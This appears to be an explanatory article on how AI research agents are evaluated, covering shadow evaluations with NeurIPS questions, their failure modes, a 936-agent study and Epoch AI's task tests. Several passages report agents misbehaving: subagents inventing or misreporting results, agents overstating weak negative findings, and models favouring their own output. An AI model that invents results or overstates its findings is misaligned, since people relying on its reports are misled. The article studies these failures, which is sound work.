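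Reviewers also have limited time and may not be experts on the question. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. A reviewer who follows these instructions could easily miss a misattributed number.

Yamada and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with the second human committee from the 2021 experiment. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. Both scored 66%, with the program tested on papers from after its training data ended. The human committee wrongly accepted 17% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 52% of the accepted ones, while the program wrongly accepted 52% and wrongly rejected 17%. A program can therefore match human accuracy and still be far too lenient for its acceptance of a paper to serve as a pass mark.

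### The case for blind review

Yamada and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of their system's work. Reviewers apply the same standards to people and agents, and they can't favour or punish a paper for being AI-generated if they don't know it is. The developers also don't write the marking criteria or set the pass mark, though developers often do when they evaluate their own systems.

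This is a good argument, despite the randomness of peer review. If a developer submitted 50 unselected papers and reported every decision, much of the luck would average out. The bigger obstacle is the burden on reviewers, who would have to read 50 papers of unknown quality. Yamada and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach in August 2026, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the resulting papers. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

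The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect when new data made a model less accurate, without going off for harmless changes.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics processors, its own computer and web access. It could also request reviews from a subagent (a second copy of the model working on a separate task) that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

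The team logged three interventions. It patched a scaffold bug that kept crashing the sessions, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for more readable versions of the papers because the first ones were nearly incomprehensible. After the patch, the scaffold recovered from each crash by restarting the session with a short summary, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. There were 14 of these restarts in the detector run and five in the personality run.

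Both authors rejected the papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the traits seemed hand-picked. The agent also measured a trait partly by counting words associated with it, after training the model on text full of such words. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, said it committed a "proof by example" fallacy because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

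The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented processors and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of 11 surveyed collaborators expected an agent to get stuck on errors, but the scaffold bug was the only technical problem that needed a person. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

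Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes from the logs:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | The agents drew firm conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
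| Uncreative responses to flaws | When reviews were critical, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research |
| Ineffective backtracking | The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the 100 or more that remained |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent |
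| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used its credit for the best reviewing tool |

These failures reinforced each other. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas and tested them in quick, weak experiments. When those experiments failed, the agents moved on to safer ideas. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The scaffold required 48 hours of exploration, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

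The agents made poor use of the AI reviews. Over about 15 rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that recommended acceptance.

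We can't tell from this how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. The test also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings.

### One run recorded twice

A stage-coverage table would credit the detector agent with everything:

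| System | Literature | Hypothesis | Experiment | Validation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The ticks are defensible, since the agent searched the literature, proposed hypotheses, tested them, checked its results and wrote a paper. Here is the same run with a standard, a result and the human help for each stage:

| Stage | Standard | Result | Human help |
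|---|---|---|---|
| Literature grounding | Finds the closest earlier work and adds to it | Partly met: a strong review, but the proposed method closely follows earlier ones | Authors' brief named several existing methods |
| Hypothesis generation | Plausible, testable ideas | Met: similar to the authors' own early ideas | Authors wrote the question and listed four model properties to exploit |
| Experimentation | Tests broad enough to support the conclusion | Not met: mostly artificial changes to the data | Team patched the scaffold bug |
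| Validation | Withdraws conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Not met: caught a statistical error but kept the "no signal" claim | Team allowed an extra day |
| Reporting | Clear and within the conference's limits | Not met: too long, with clarity rated 2 of 4 | Team asked for a more readable version |

These standards come from the author's review, so they are less reliable than standards set before the run. A full record would also link to the artifacts, but Kirgis and colleagues withheld this agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished.

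The agent completed all five stages but clearly passed only one. The experimentation row is the most informative. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Marking this stage with a tick would give the agent full credit, even though its experiments were too narrow to answer the question.

The validation row shows that a check can work on one problem and fail on a bigger one. When a test on another model seemed to reverse the agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake, which is real validation. But it kept a conclusion that went far beyond its evidence, even after ten rounds of review that each ended in "Weak Reject".

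The help with the hypothesis is easy to miss. Kirgis and colleagues write that the authors phrased the questions without hinting at promising paths. But the detector brief listed four special properties of these models, with a warning that ignoring them would waste information. The agent then tried signals from inside the model, which failed, and Nguyen wrote that this matched experience in the field. The brief may have made the task harder by steering the agent towards an unpromising approach.

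The overall grade of 1 out of 6 is almost as uninformative as the five ticks. The agent could probably save a researcher weeks of engineering on a well-designed study, but someone who saw only the grade might think it was useless.

### The repeat and the objections

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. They report many of the same failures, including weak experiments and no new contribution. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. In its favour, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative result honestly and found a dataset with real changes. The authors' published grades cover only the two Opus runs, so the comparison depends on the team's reading of the draft and logs.

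The agents also mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways. The Opus agents left most of their money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost 100 hours left. Both planned poorly, but the two problems need different remedies.

Grades for two papers show little about how often such an agent would succeed, because two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. The logs are better evidence, because the team saw similar behaviour in all five of its runs, including two pilots that it judged too poor to send to the authors. But the same people designed the test and interpreted the logs, and the runs covered only two research questions.

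The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They co-authored the evaluation, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. Readers can check some of the criticisms without trusting the graders' taste, such as that the papers were too long and that they concluded no signal works because a few had failed.

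Bias is therefore unlikely to have turned good papers into rejects, though it could have lowered a grade by a point. A stronger test would mix an agent's paper with attempts by researchers who had the same six days, and hide who wrote each one. Without that test, we don't know how a person would have done in the same time. The original authors had months and far more computing power, but the agents had to answer only one question from each paper.

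虎嗅网 reports that Cong Lu, who co-created The AI Scientist, thinks the scaffold was too loose and that a more restrictive one, like The AI Scientist's, could easily have solved some of the problems. This seems right for page limits, minimum exploration times and the use of reviews, which software can enforce. It is less clear how a scaffold would make an agent think of a better experiment. If the scaffold's designers supplied guidance on experiments, they would be doing more of the research themselves.

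Sayash Kapoor, one of the evaluation's lead authors, replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold. After the pilots, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold, with limited success. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the research agents had done with their experiments.

### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so the two grades shouldn't be used to describe current agents. Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Testing Fable 5 fairly may be hard because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

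*Into the Unknown* seems to include the closest test of these models so far. Lee and colleagues sent each participating scientist three anonymous follow-ups to the scientist's own paper, one by each model, in random order. The scientists knew that AI had written the follow-ups but not which model had written each one, which removes one source of bias that Kirgis and colleagues couldn't avoid.

Lee and colleagues used the scientists' feedback mainly to check their rubric, which covered 97% of the major weaknesses and 89% of the comments on quality and impact. This suggests that a detailed rubric can cover most of what an expert will dislike. It doesn't show that the rubric weights each problem correctly, and incorrect weighting was the main trouble with the AI reviews in the shadow evaluations.

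The scientists' original papers were already public and no human had finished the follow-ups, so this was not strictly a shadow evaluation. But it could cover more questions than one, because the evaluator doesn't have to find unpublished papers or finish before they appear.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), published in November, describes a much larger study in which 936 agents spent 12 weeks writing 936 studies, reviewing each other's work and founding a journal. The 35 laboratories were real research groups run by people, but the agents worked on computers, mostly training or examining small language models. People provided the hardware and budgets and chose the research topics. They weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers, though a rule against helping is weaker evidence than a log of what people did.

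Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

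The study's own tests give good reason to distrust these scores. The researchers tested 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers from the text alone, and all of them failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words. The Gemini judges also read only text.

A more concrete comparison covers what 125 agent studies and 166 human papers contributed to continual learning, which is training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The gap between typical human and agent work is probably smaller, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies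 hadn't been through any such selection.

The agents' journal shows how much a verdict depends on what reviewers can see. Referees who read only the text identified the hidden flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in which the authors had fixed or openly acknowledged the flaw.

Running the code was far more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into tests and ran them on the papers' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. In another case, an agent checked its own submission after a warning from the editor and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

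The agents still often misinterpreted sound numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. An agent that does this can reach the wrong conclusion even if its code and result files pass an audit.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind InnovationEval, tested models on the work its staff do. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. These tasks are smaller than the projects in a shadow evaluation, but Epoch's staff already know what they would accept from a colleague.

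In an October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a November round, which also covered six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds were comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. But no model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

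Work that averages 82% can be very useful to an employer or barely useful, depending on what is missing. A badly formatted chart takes minutes to fix, but in Epoch's research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to choose the best version wouldn't reliably solve the problem.
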